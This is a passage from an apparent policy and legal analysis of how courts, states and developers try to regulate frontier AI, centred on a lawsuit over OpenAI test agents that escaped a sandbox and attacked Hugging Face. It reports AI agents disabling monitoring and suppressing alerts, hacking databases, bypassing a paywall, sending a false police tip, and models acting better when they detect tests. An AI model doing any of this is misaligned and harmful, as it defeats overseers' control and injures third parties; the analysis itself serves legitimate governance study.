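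He is right that other developers have the same problem. Anthropic found three earlier intrusions when it reviewed its tests, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. In a separate suit against five developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts.

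This is a weak defense on the merits. Judge Hand, the author of the Hand formula, rejected a similar argument in 1932 in *The T.J. Hooper*. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios either, but Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The fact that escapes are common may even hurt OpenAI, because common problems are easier to foresee. But the July attack prompted Anthropic's review, so some of the knowledge about escapes came too late to help the state.

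Pusateri's point is stronger as an objection to the remedy. If a court makes OpenAI spend more on containment while its rivals continue as before, some dangerous testing may happen elsewhere. A rule for all developers would avoid that, but Bonta can't write one, and other developers would take a ruling against OpenAI as a warning.

The state also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. Boone reports that the complaint cites the company's October announcement that agents inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such findings is risky. A court could limit that effect by reducing the penalty when a company discloses problems promptly. But the state also complains that OpenAI withheld details, and a company that gets credit for openness should lose it for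 holding back the worst cases.

### How nuisance suits have fared

States and cities have often used public nuisance law against industries whose products cause widespread harm, with mixed results in the lead paint and opioid cases.

| Case | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island against lead paint makers | State lost on appeal, 2008 | The companies no longer controlled the paint, and the court saw no interference with a public right |
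| California cities and counties against lead paint makers | Companies lost on appeal in 2017 and settled for $305 million in 2019 | They had promoted paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous |
| Oklahoma against Johnson & Johnson over opioids | State lost a $465 million judgment on appeal, 2021 | The company did not control the drugs after selling them |
| California counties and Oakland against opioid makers | Companies won at trial, 2021 | No proof that misleading marketing had caused medically unnecessary prescriptions |
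| San Francisco against Walgreens over opioids | City won at trial in 2022 and settled for $230 million in 2023 | The company's own pharmacies had filled suspicious prescriptions without proper checks |

The case against OpenAI most resembles the one against Walgreens, because both concern what a company did in its own operations. The objection about control that defeated Rhode Island and Oklahoma does not apply, since OpenAI built the sandbox, ran the agents and could have switched them off. California's courts are also less strict about control. In the lead paint case, it was enough that the companies had helped create the danger, even though they had sold the paint decades earlier. Causation should also be easier to prove, because OpenAI's logs can link the agents to the attack more directly than sales records can link an advertisement to an overdose.

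The weakest part of the state's case is its claim of harm to the public. Lead paint had poisoned children in thousands of homes, and opioids had killed people in every city that sued. The July attack is known to have hit Hugging Face and at least one other company. A judge might accept that many people depend on Hugging Face, or that the other incidents together affected enough people. But an attack on a power grid is still only a fear. Courts can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs, but they normally want proof that the harm is likely.

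OpenAI can also argue that there is nothing left to abate because it has already strengthened its safeguards. That argument depends on whether the new safeguards work. The October announcement about disabled monitoring helps the state on this point, as does the state's claim that nobody outside OpenAI knows the full number of incidents.

If the state wins, a judge will have to decide what safe testing requires. The judge could order OpenAI to use a physically separate network, for instance, or to accept outside monitors with the power to stop a test. Judges have little experience with such questions, and the right precautions will change as models improve. The California lead paint case took 19 years from filing to settlement. If this case took as long, today's sandboxes would be long obsolete by the end. A settlement in which OpenAI accepts outside inspection may therefore be more useful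 than a final judgment.

The case is at an early stage. Bonta defended it in his newsletter on November 22, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had announced a ruling by December 5. OpenAI normally has 30 days after receiving the complaint to answer it or ask the judge to dismiss it.

### A proposal for criminal liability

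In August, before California sued, Darryl Slabe, a research fellow and former lawyer, proposed making it a crime for an AI company to fail to prevent serious harm by its systems. If people had done what OpenAI's agents did, they would have committed several crimes. But an AI system isn't a legal person, and no existing offense clearly covers the company. American law usually holds a corporation responsible for crimes its employees commit at work, while English law mainly holds it responsible for those of its senior managers. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a manager, and it has no guilty mind in the legal sense.

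Slabe bases the proposed AI offense on a 2023 British law under which a large organization is guilty if someone acting for it commits fraud for its benefit, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud.

1. The prosecution proves that an AI system caused harm above a set level. It need not show that the system knew or intended anything.
2. It also proves that the defendant developed and deployed the system. Using a model inside the company counts as deployment, so the offense would cover testing like OpenAI's.
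3. The company escapes conviction if it proves that it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence.

The law professor Mihailis Diamantis instead proposes treating the AI system like an employee, so that its acts count as the company's. Slabe objects that this would make a careful company as guilty as a careless one. Prosecutors would also have to fit an AI's behavior into crimes written for people, and infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful acts that could be expensive to investigate.

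Slabe argues that damages only move money between two parties, whereas a conviction condemns the conduct. A court could also withdraw a model or put the company on probation, with a supervised compliance program. California's civil suit could achieve some of these advantages without a new crime. It could lead to a public trial of OpenAI's safeguards and a supervised order, and the state would have to meet a lower standard of proof than in a criminal case.

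Slabe argues that the plan should allow a defense, even for an activity this dangerous, because American courts largely confine strict criminal liability to regulatory offenses with modest penalties. Convicting a company that had done everything right would also make a conviction less meaningful and could deter valuable work. This argument is persuasive, and Slabe would still accept strict liability for simpler breaches, such as a missed reporting deadline.

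Making the company prove its innocence raises a constitutional problem in the United States, where prosecutors must prove every element of a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The Supreme Court has let states make defendants prove certain defenses, and Slabe cites cases in which the Court upheld convictions of executives for violations by their employees. But Slabe also describes the new offense as a negligence crime "with the onus of persuasion reversed". A defendant would cite that phrase to argue that carelessness is an element of the crime, so the state must prove it. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring the company only to produce some evidence of its precautions, which prosecutors would then have to disprove.

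The minimum level of harm is just as important, and Slabe does not set it. An offense that required $1 billion of damage would not cover the July attack, while one that required only $10,000 could lead to a prosecution when an agent deleted a small firm's files. Developers and experts also still disagree about which precautions are reasonable, which weakens Slabe's claim that a responsible laboratory would have little to worry about. That uncertainty is likely to alarm a company more in a criminal court than in a civil one.

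The threat of prosecution could also make companies more secretive. After the July attack, OpenAI published a long report and let outside investigators study the agents' behavior. Lawyers for a company facing a criminal charge would probably advise against both. Slabe expects few convictions and hopes the law would work mainly by changing how companies behave, so a loss of openness would be a serious drawback. A statute could reduce that loss by treating prompt disclosure and cooperation with investigators as evidence of due diligence.

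## Attempts to limit the development and release of frontier AI

California is suing to change how OpenAI tests its models. Four days before the state sued, four nonprofits asked a San Francisco court for a much broader order that would stop OpenAI and its main rivals from building more capable models. That order would limit production, as the DEA's opioid quotas do. Governments and developers are also restricting who may use advanced chips and the most capable models, and Anthropic has slowed part of its work.

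### The suit to halt development

Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business on November 12, 2026, under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

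- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems;
- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

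No statute prohibits companies from building superintelligence, so the nonprofits also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Their argument about hacking is stronger because criminal law already bans breaking into computers, but those laws generally require a person to have acted knowingly. OpenAI can also reply that it was testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face, not deploying them.

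EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one they had on the day of the complaint. The order would also bar them from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research into more capable ones. The companies could go on selling their existing systems, as the 2010 drilling moratorium let existing wells keep pumping.

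Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". It also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

These warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. Altman spoke months before he and others founded OpenAI. Amodei's figure covers everything anyone might do with AI, so it doesn't show how much danger would remain if five American companies stopped while others carried on.

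The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its partners cite better evidence in a stock-market filing, where Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies tend to list every conceivable risk in such filings to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, but Anthropic was still describing the judgment-proof problem. That problem is a good reason to act before a disaster, though not necessarily to order a halt.

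### Obstacles in court

Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they lost money or property, a limit that does not apply to the state. Swenson (2026) reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* that the nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the dangers of AI. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time fighting an insurer's policy. The nonprofits can probably meet this requirement, although the companies will say that these groups would campaign against dangerous technology anyway.

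A harder problem for the nonprofits is that the harm so far doesn't justify halting development. AI agents have broken into databases and sent a false tip to the police, but a judge could respond by requiring stronger containment and outside monitoring instead. To justify a halt, the nonprofits have to show that more capable models will probably cause much worse harm and that no lesser order would prevent it.

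Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of control problems persuasive but the injunction much harder to justify. The complaint tends to equate incomplete understanding of a model with having no control over it. Nobody can predict every effect of a new drug either, but regulators allow drugs whose risks they can test and monitor.

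The nonprofits also face a wider balancing test than California does. In a suit against development itself, the court must weigh the total value of AI, including medical discoveries that nobody has made yet, and no judge can reliably estimate that value.

Someone would also have to supervise a court-ordered halt on "more capable" models. The term has no agreed meaning, since a new model might write better software but be worse at chemistry. If a developer retrained a model to stop it deceiving users, and the new version also scored two points higher on a mathematics test, the order could ban the safer model if read literally. The court would also need inspectors inside five companies to find out what they were training.

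California judges can decline to issue orders they would struggle to supervise. In 2007 an appeals court refused to let nursing home residents use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce staffing levels, partly because a court would have had to track staffing at many facilities and a state agency was better placed to do it. A court supervising limits on frontier AI might have to compare unreleased models, which is much harder than counting nurses.

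States have asked for narrower limits, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, a request that was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. That is close to a ban, because nobody knows how to ensure this. Florida's condition is easier to meet and to check, since a court can see whether an outside monitor is present.

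Florida's request may already have had some effect. After the state filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards in place.

### Licenses for advanced chips

To limit production, officials need a quantity they can measure. They can measure oxycodone by weight, and the nearest equivalent for AI is computing power. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips, and a few companies design and make nearly all of them.

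The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for advanced chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department can therefore block the computing service even if the chips never enter China.

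Early signs suggest this could slow Chinese developers considerably. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a leading Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major models to double, to a year or more, if it lost all access to overseas chips. But the rule relies on data center operators knowing who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent chips through a subsidiary or a middleman, much as gun traffickers have other people buy guns for them.

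The rule also does not limit American developers. It controls who uses the chips, not how much AI the world produces, and its purpose is to preserve an American lead. That lead still matters for safety because it gives American companies time they could use for precautions without falling behind. Amodei supports three chip bills in Congress partly for this reason. They are MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The Chip Security bill would require exported chips to have a way to confirm their location.

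### Caps on computation and a ban on superintelligence

Some researchers want to limit everyone's computation. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty with these thresholds for training a model:

| Operations used | Rule under the draft treaty | Approximate cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 | Allowed | Under $14,000 |
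| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with reporting and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10^24 | Banned | Over $1.4 million |

The costs are based on the chip speed and rental price from the SB 1047 example. The ban starts at a hundredth of the computation that makes a company a frontier developer under California law, so it would apply to many startups. People could keep using existing models, and an international agency could make exceptions for fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

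Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so someone with an unregistered cluster could not easily break the ban.

A fixed cap on training computation becomes less restrictive as methods improve. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by two-thirds every year, after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes about 8 × 10^25. The draft treaty therefore also restricts research into more efficient training. This restriction would be far harder to enforce, because inspectors can count chips but have no similar way to track research ideas.

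The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, favors a different cap, on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers this to Amodei's approach of blocking models when they reach dangerous abilities. Deciding whether a model's safeguards are good enough leads to disputes that nobody can yet settle scientifically, whereas computing power is measurable. But developers use similar chips for research and for serving customers, so inspectors enforcing a research cap would have to check which work each chip was doing. A simple cap would also slow safety research, and exempting that research would give companies a reason to call more of their work safety research.

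The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a prohibition on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. AI below that level, including nearly everything people use today, would remain legal. The statement sets no computation threshold. A developer cannot be sure before training a model how capable it will be, so an enforceable ban would need a measurable substitute for superintelligence, such as computation or tests of ability.

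Rival governments would also have to accept any worldwide limit. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) argues that working out how to verify a pause is easier than getting competing states to join an institution when joining might mean losing an advantage. Lifland thinks an agreement with China is necessary anyway, because making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead.

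### Restricting who may use a model

Developers began limiting the sale of their most capable models before any law required it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing and added about 150 more by June, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Restricting access gives defenders time to fix their software before criminals have a comparable tool.

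On June 9 Anthropic released a similar model, Claude Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards against misuse. A few trusted organizations got Mythos 5, a version without the strict limits on biology and hacking. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep Fable from all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign staff in the United States. Amazon researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards. The government had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

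Anthropic said it had to suspend Fable for all customers, including Americans, to comply. The episode is a strong practical argument for identity checks, because a developer that can't tell its customers apart has to apply a partial restriction to everyone. Anthropic objected that no developer could make a model fully resistant to tricks that get around its safeguards. That is probably true, but it supports the government's case as much as Anthropic's. If safeguards always have gaps, the public version is only somewhat safer than the version Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell. By November the company was selling a newer model, Fable 5.2.

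OpenAI had already introduced identity checks for security work in February 2026. Through its Trusted Access for Cyber program, people who do defensive work can verify their identity and get help that the model might otherwise refuse. This resembles a prescription requirement, except that the developer both decides who qualifies and supplies the product, and it earns money from approving customers.

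Vetting also identifies users without establishing what they will do. The Center for AI Safety cites a Financial Times report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. The agency is surely a vetted customer, but other countries would not regard this use as safe. No sales restriction would have prevented OpenAI's July intrusion, which happened before the company had sold the models to anyone.

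The federal government mainly asks developers for early access to their models. An executive order that President Trump signed in June invites them to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei went further that month, writing that the release of a model that failed high safety standards should be "blocked or reversed", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

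Age limits address a different danger, mainly harm to the users themselves. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, sets rules for minors' use of companion chatbots but no age limit. A company that knows a user is a minor must remind them every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots from minors, because he feared it would lead to a total ban on their use by young people.

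Australia went further in March 2026, when industry codes began to require services whose chatbots can produce sexual or self-harm material to check users' ages and keep minors from accessing that material. These checks are easier to justify than a general limit on chatbots, since teenagers can still use chatbots for homework. But adults must also prove their age, which many will dislike when the conversation is private.

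### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

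The company also paused the release of new frontier models to the general public until it improves the filters that detect misuse, and it began moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models.

Anthropic had already paused some training before the November delay. After two incidents in July, it stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). The November delay is more unusual because Anthropic chose it in advance,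 whereas the earlier pause was a response to a failure. As recently as June, the company had indicated that it would not pause unless others did.

How much time does this buy? The AI Futures Project modeled the delay and the waiting periods. Its median estimates are:

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for research | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
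| 60- to 90-day wait | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

The six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's staff and models can keep improving their methods until January, and then train a better model than they could have trained in November. A waiting period keeps the newest model out of the research, and because it applies to every new model, the lost time adds up.

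Lifland says that the estimates for the longer wait are highly uncertain and that the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay. The figures for waiting periods also assume that developers apply them repeatedly throughout a period of very rapid progress. Although the numbers are rough, the comparison between measures is probably sound, and it suggests that headlines about a six-week pause exaggerate how much such a pause slows AI.

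The six-week delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it to improve security. A thief who copies the weights can use the model without its safeguards, and better security would reduce that risk even if the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six weeks is also a real commercial sacrifice, since Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The main weakness of acting alone is that rivals can use the time to catch up.

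Nobody can enforce Anthropic's plan, either. Under SB 53, even a promise in the company's published safety framework would be binding only until the company changed the framework. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in September, calls for companies to commission outside safety checks but has no binding timetable or sanctions.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants Congress to impose binding rules on the whole industry. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days and slower development at the frontier. He also wants the government to be able to block a model's training or internal use, as well as its release. Agencies would need that power to prevent an accident like OpenAI's in July.

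Amodei rejects a complete halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland's group would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. The two sides disagree mainly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei's plan could fit within the American lead if a year or two of careful work is enough, but not if the work takes ten years.

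### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Each leading developer would lose less by slowing down with the others than by slowing down alone, but an agreement to do so may be illegal. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would require, and that this made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

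The alleged agreement was made in public. On September 12, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower gains in capability. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favorably the same day.

The subscribers must first prove an agreement. Antitrust law lets a company slow down by itself, and it lets rivals slow down at the same time if each decides independently. Approving of an essay does not commit a company to training fewer models. Amodei also wrote that the government might need to grant a narrow waiver before companies could hold certain safety discussions, which suggests that he did not think they had a deal. Altman's reply helps the subscribers more, because he said that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to begin.

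If there was an agreement, the companies would have trouble defending it as a safety measure. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider this argument, because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is too dangerous. Courts weigh only how an agreement helps or harms competition, so evidence that a slowdown would save lives might not help the developers.

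The damages could be large. If 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and an agreed six-week delay makes the service worth 5% less over that time, they lose about $1.50 each, or $75 million in total. Antitrust law triples the award to $225 million, which is 225 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. Subscribers would find it hard to prove even a 5% loss, because nobody knows what the missing model would have been like, but the threat of a lawsuit still gives company lawyers a reason to advise against cooperation.

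That threat mostly concerns limits on output. Companies face much less legal risk when they share ways to secure model weights or test for dangerous abilities, as nuclear operators share safety practices through INPO. They can also lobby together for a law that slows all of them. The subscribers say they do not object to that, and complying with such a law would not be a conspiracy.

The government could also directly protect an agreement among AI companies from antitrust claims. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense and gives participants a defense against such claims. Officials used it during the Covid-19 pandemic to let companies coordinate supplies of protective equipment. Using it for a slowdown in AI would be legally uncertain, and Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. A new antitrust exemption looks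 no easier to obtain. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate free of antitrust law.

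## What frontier AI shares with the older industries and where it differs

Attempts to control frontier AI borrow tools from the regulation of older industries, where each tool worked only under certain conditions. A quota works only if officials can count the product and there are few enough producers to inspect. A damages suit requires harm that someone can trace to a company with enough money to pay. All restrictions work better when buyers have no easy substitute and the regulator knows what to require.

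| Case | Countable product | Few producers | Traceable harm | Firm able to pay | Easy substitutes | Informed regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opioids | Yes, by weight | Yes | Partly, through sales records | Distributors yes, Purdue no | Heroin, illegal fentanyl | About output, not diversion |
| Firearms | Yes | A few large, many small | To the gun, rarely to the maker's fault | Not always | Guns already in circulation | Little oversight of design |
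| Vaccines | Yes | Very few | In large groups, seldom in one person | Not in the 1980s | Almost none | Yes, for most risks |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | The release yes, a later cancer hardly | Up to about $16.3 billion | Gas, coal, wind, solar | Yes |
| Offshore oil | Yes | Fairly few | Yes | BP yes, small firms no | Oil from elsewhere | Only partly in 2010 |
| Frontier AI | Chips yes, abilities no | Yes, at the frontier | Often for hosted models, rarely for published weights | For moderate harm only | Yes, including free models | Not yet |

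The reasons for the AI entries, from left to right, are these:

- Officials can count chips and training operations, but these are an increasingly poor guide to danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini beat many larger models at coding in 2024, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out. Such models also do better when they get more computing time to answer.
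- Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies at the frontier. Many more people can modify a model once its weights are public.
- A hosted model leaves logs with its developer, but a downloaded one does not.
- A large developer could pay billions of dollars in damages. A pandemic that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion at the value American agencies place on a life.
- A customer who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026.
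- The US government's testing agency had completed just over 40 model evaluations by May 2026, according to Fortune (2026). American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*

None of the older industries matches AI on all six conditions. AI is most like nuclear power in having few leading producers and a small chance of an enormous loss. It is more like opioids in how easily users can switch suppliers.

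### Approving models like drugs

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said that future AI models should go through a process before release "just like an FDA drug". Carpenter and Ezell call this approval regulation. A company has to run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may move to the next stage. Companies take the tests seriously because the regulator can refuse.

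Drug approval works partly because a drug is a fixed molecule, so every patient's experience is evidence about the same product. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none suffers liver failure, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. Doctors also know in advance to check the liver. Companies must register a drug before testing it on people, and insurers seldom pay for unapproved drugs, so it is hard to run a drug business in secret.

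Users can change an AI model after approval by training it further or connecting it to other software, and someone would have to decide when the result counts as a new product. Running 3,000 test conversations without harm is also weaker evidence of safety than giving a drug to 3,000 patients who stay healthy, because an attacker searches for the one request that works and a model may behave better when it detects a test. Testers also tend to look for failures they have already imagined. Before 2008, regulators stress-tested the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

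Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. A failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but a thief can copy an unreleased model, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. A regulator could instead require approval before training, but it would then have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to AI approval are enforcing the rules and finding reliable warning signs of a catastrophe. They don't rule approval out, since drug regulation took most of a century to develop. The 1906 drug law only let officials act against drugs already on sale. Officials began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s, and from 1962 manufacturers had to prove that their drugs worked. Reporting rules and shared testing methods could similarly prepare the way for AI approval. But Carpenter and Ezell concede that the first catastrophe might be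 too severe to learn from.

Drug companies earn most from their newest products, so they have good reason to be honest with the regulator that will decide whether to approve the next one. A regulator that approved AI models would have even more leverage, because developers replace their models every few months. Oversight of drugs after approval is a poorer example to follow. Five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

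Hacking may be the best ability to start with. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) argues that hacking is unusually easy to test, because a model either exploits a software flaw or fails to. President Trump's June executive order directs the National Security Agency and others to develop a classified test of this ability and to set the level at which a model qualifies for government review. The article mainly objects that developers may decline the review. The test would measure only what a model can do, and defenders use the same ability to find and repair flaws, so a high score is a good reason to examine a model but not to ban it automatically.

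The executive order creates no license, compulsory test or veto, according to WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026). In the same month, officials still kept Anthropic's Fable 5 under export controls from June 12 to June 30, and OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request (Whitford, *OpenAI limits model release following latest US government intervention*, 2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that the company had received only verbal evidence.

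Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that this informal system may be worse than drug-style approval because it has no public standards, written reasons or means of appeal. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that also opposes drug-style approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress calls the practice de facto licensing and wants Congress to set a clear process that includes a power to restrict a model temporarily.

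### Boilers, meat and motor cars

Older safety laws show how early regulation can go wrong. In 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, and about 150 people died or went missing. Congress then required inspections but did not define a safe boiler. Local judges chose the inspectors, and many people who understood boilers had a financial interest in building them.

After another disaster, Congress passed a law in 1852 that listed acceptable boiler materials, required a pressure test and made pilots and engineers get licenses. But enforcement still varied from place to place. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, which was badly overloaded and had a poorly repaired boiler, exploded on the Mississippi and killed an estimated 1,700 people. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

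The 1906 drug law required honest labels, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1911 that a seller could still make false claims about a cure if the label listed the ingredients accurately. SB 53 has a similar weakness, since it requires a developer to be honest about its safety plan but doesn't require the plan to be good. The 1906 meat inspection law went further and put federal inspectors inside the plants. The largest meatpackers came to support it, partly because taxpayers paid for the inspections, while smaller rivals struggled with the cost of complying. That is a reason for caution when leading AI developers endorse a rule, though the revenue thresholds in California and New York spare small companies most of the cost.

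A fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could become badly matched to the technology, as Britain's limits on steam vehicles did. From 1865, Britain limited these vehicles to four miles an hour on country roads and two in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote the law for engines that could weigh 14 tons, but it also covered the one-ton motor cars that appeared later, and the main limits lasted until 1896.

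The steamboat comparison supports precise standards and a national inspectorate, but it is less reassuring about timing. Congress was able to take 33 years to get from the first law to the last because each explosion killed only people on or near one boat. Inspectors also had a simple test of whether a boiler could hold pressure, while nobody has an equally good test of whether a model will stay under control.

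### Regulating the company instead of the model

Approving models is difficult largely because a model is hard to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the company instead, as the law often does with banks. A pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, but a safe bank account can become risky overnight if the bank is badly run. AI is closer to banking, because a model's safety depends on how its developer monitors it, guards it and connects it to other systems.

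Their sample rule would cover any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. Officials could then avoid some questions about how to measure training computation, such as whether to count failed runs or the computing power used to generate training data. The rule would also address dangers that have little to do with any single model, such as a saboteur on the staff, a stolen algorithm or hundreds of small models working together. A developer could report at regular intervals on the dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, and again before a decision likely to add major ones, without having to judge whether an update was a "new" model.

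This approach would have suited OpenAI's July failure, which concerned containment and monitoring. A spending test would also close one of SB 53's gaps by covering a laboratory that spends billions but has almost no revenue.

A developer might try to escape company-based rules by dividing its research among several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already look through such arrangements in banking and employment law, and that with so few developers the arrangement would be obvious. They have no good answer to the problem of smaller companies behind the frontier building dangerous models. If the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell by two-thirds a year, a model that costs $1 billion to develop now would cost about $37 million in three years, far below their threshold. Company-based rules are therefore best for new dangers, while only a few companies can create them.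 Nuclear regulators use both approaches, licensing each reactor and also checking that its owner can pay its share after an accident.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should try to confine powerful AI to a few companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they group AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world but left people in control. They object to licenses for building models, bans on publishing model weights and other policies meant to limit who has advanced AI, because the knowledge needed to build models is already widespread and criminals can ignore a license. Concentrating AI in a few companies would also leave many businesses dependent on the same model, so one flaw could affect them all, much as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

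An alternative is to build resilience by strengthening whatever an attacker is likely to target. Email filters stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. These defenses remain useful even if predictions about AI turn out to be wrong.

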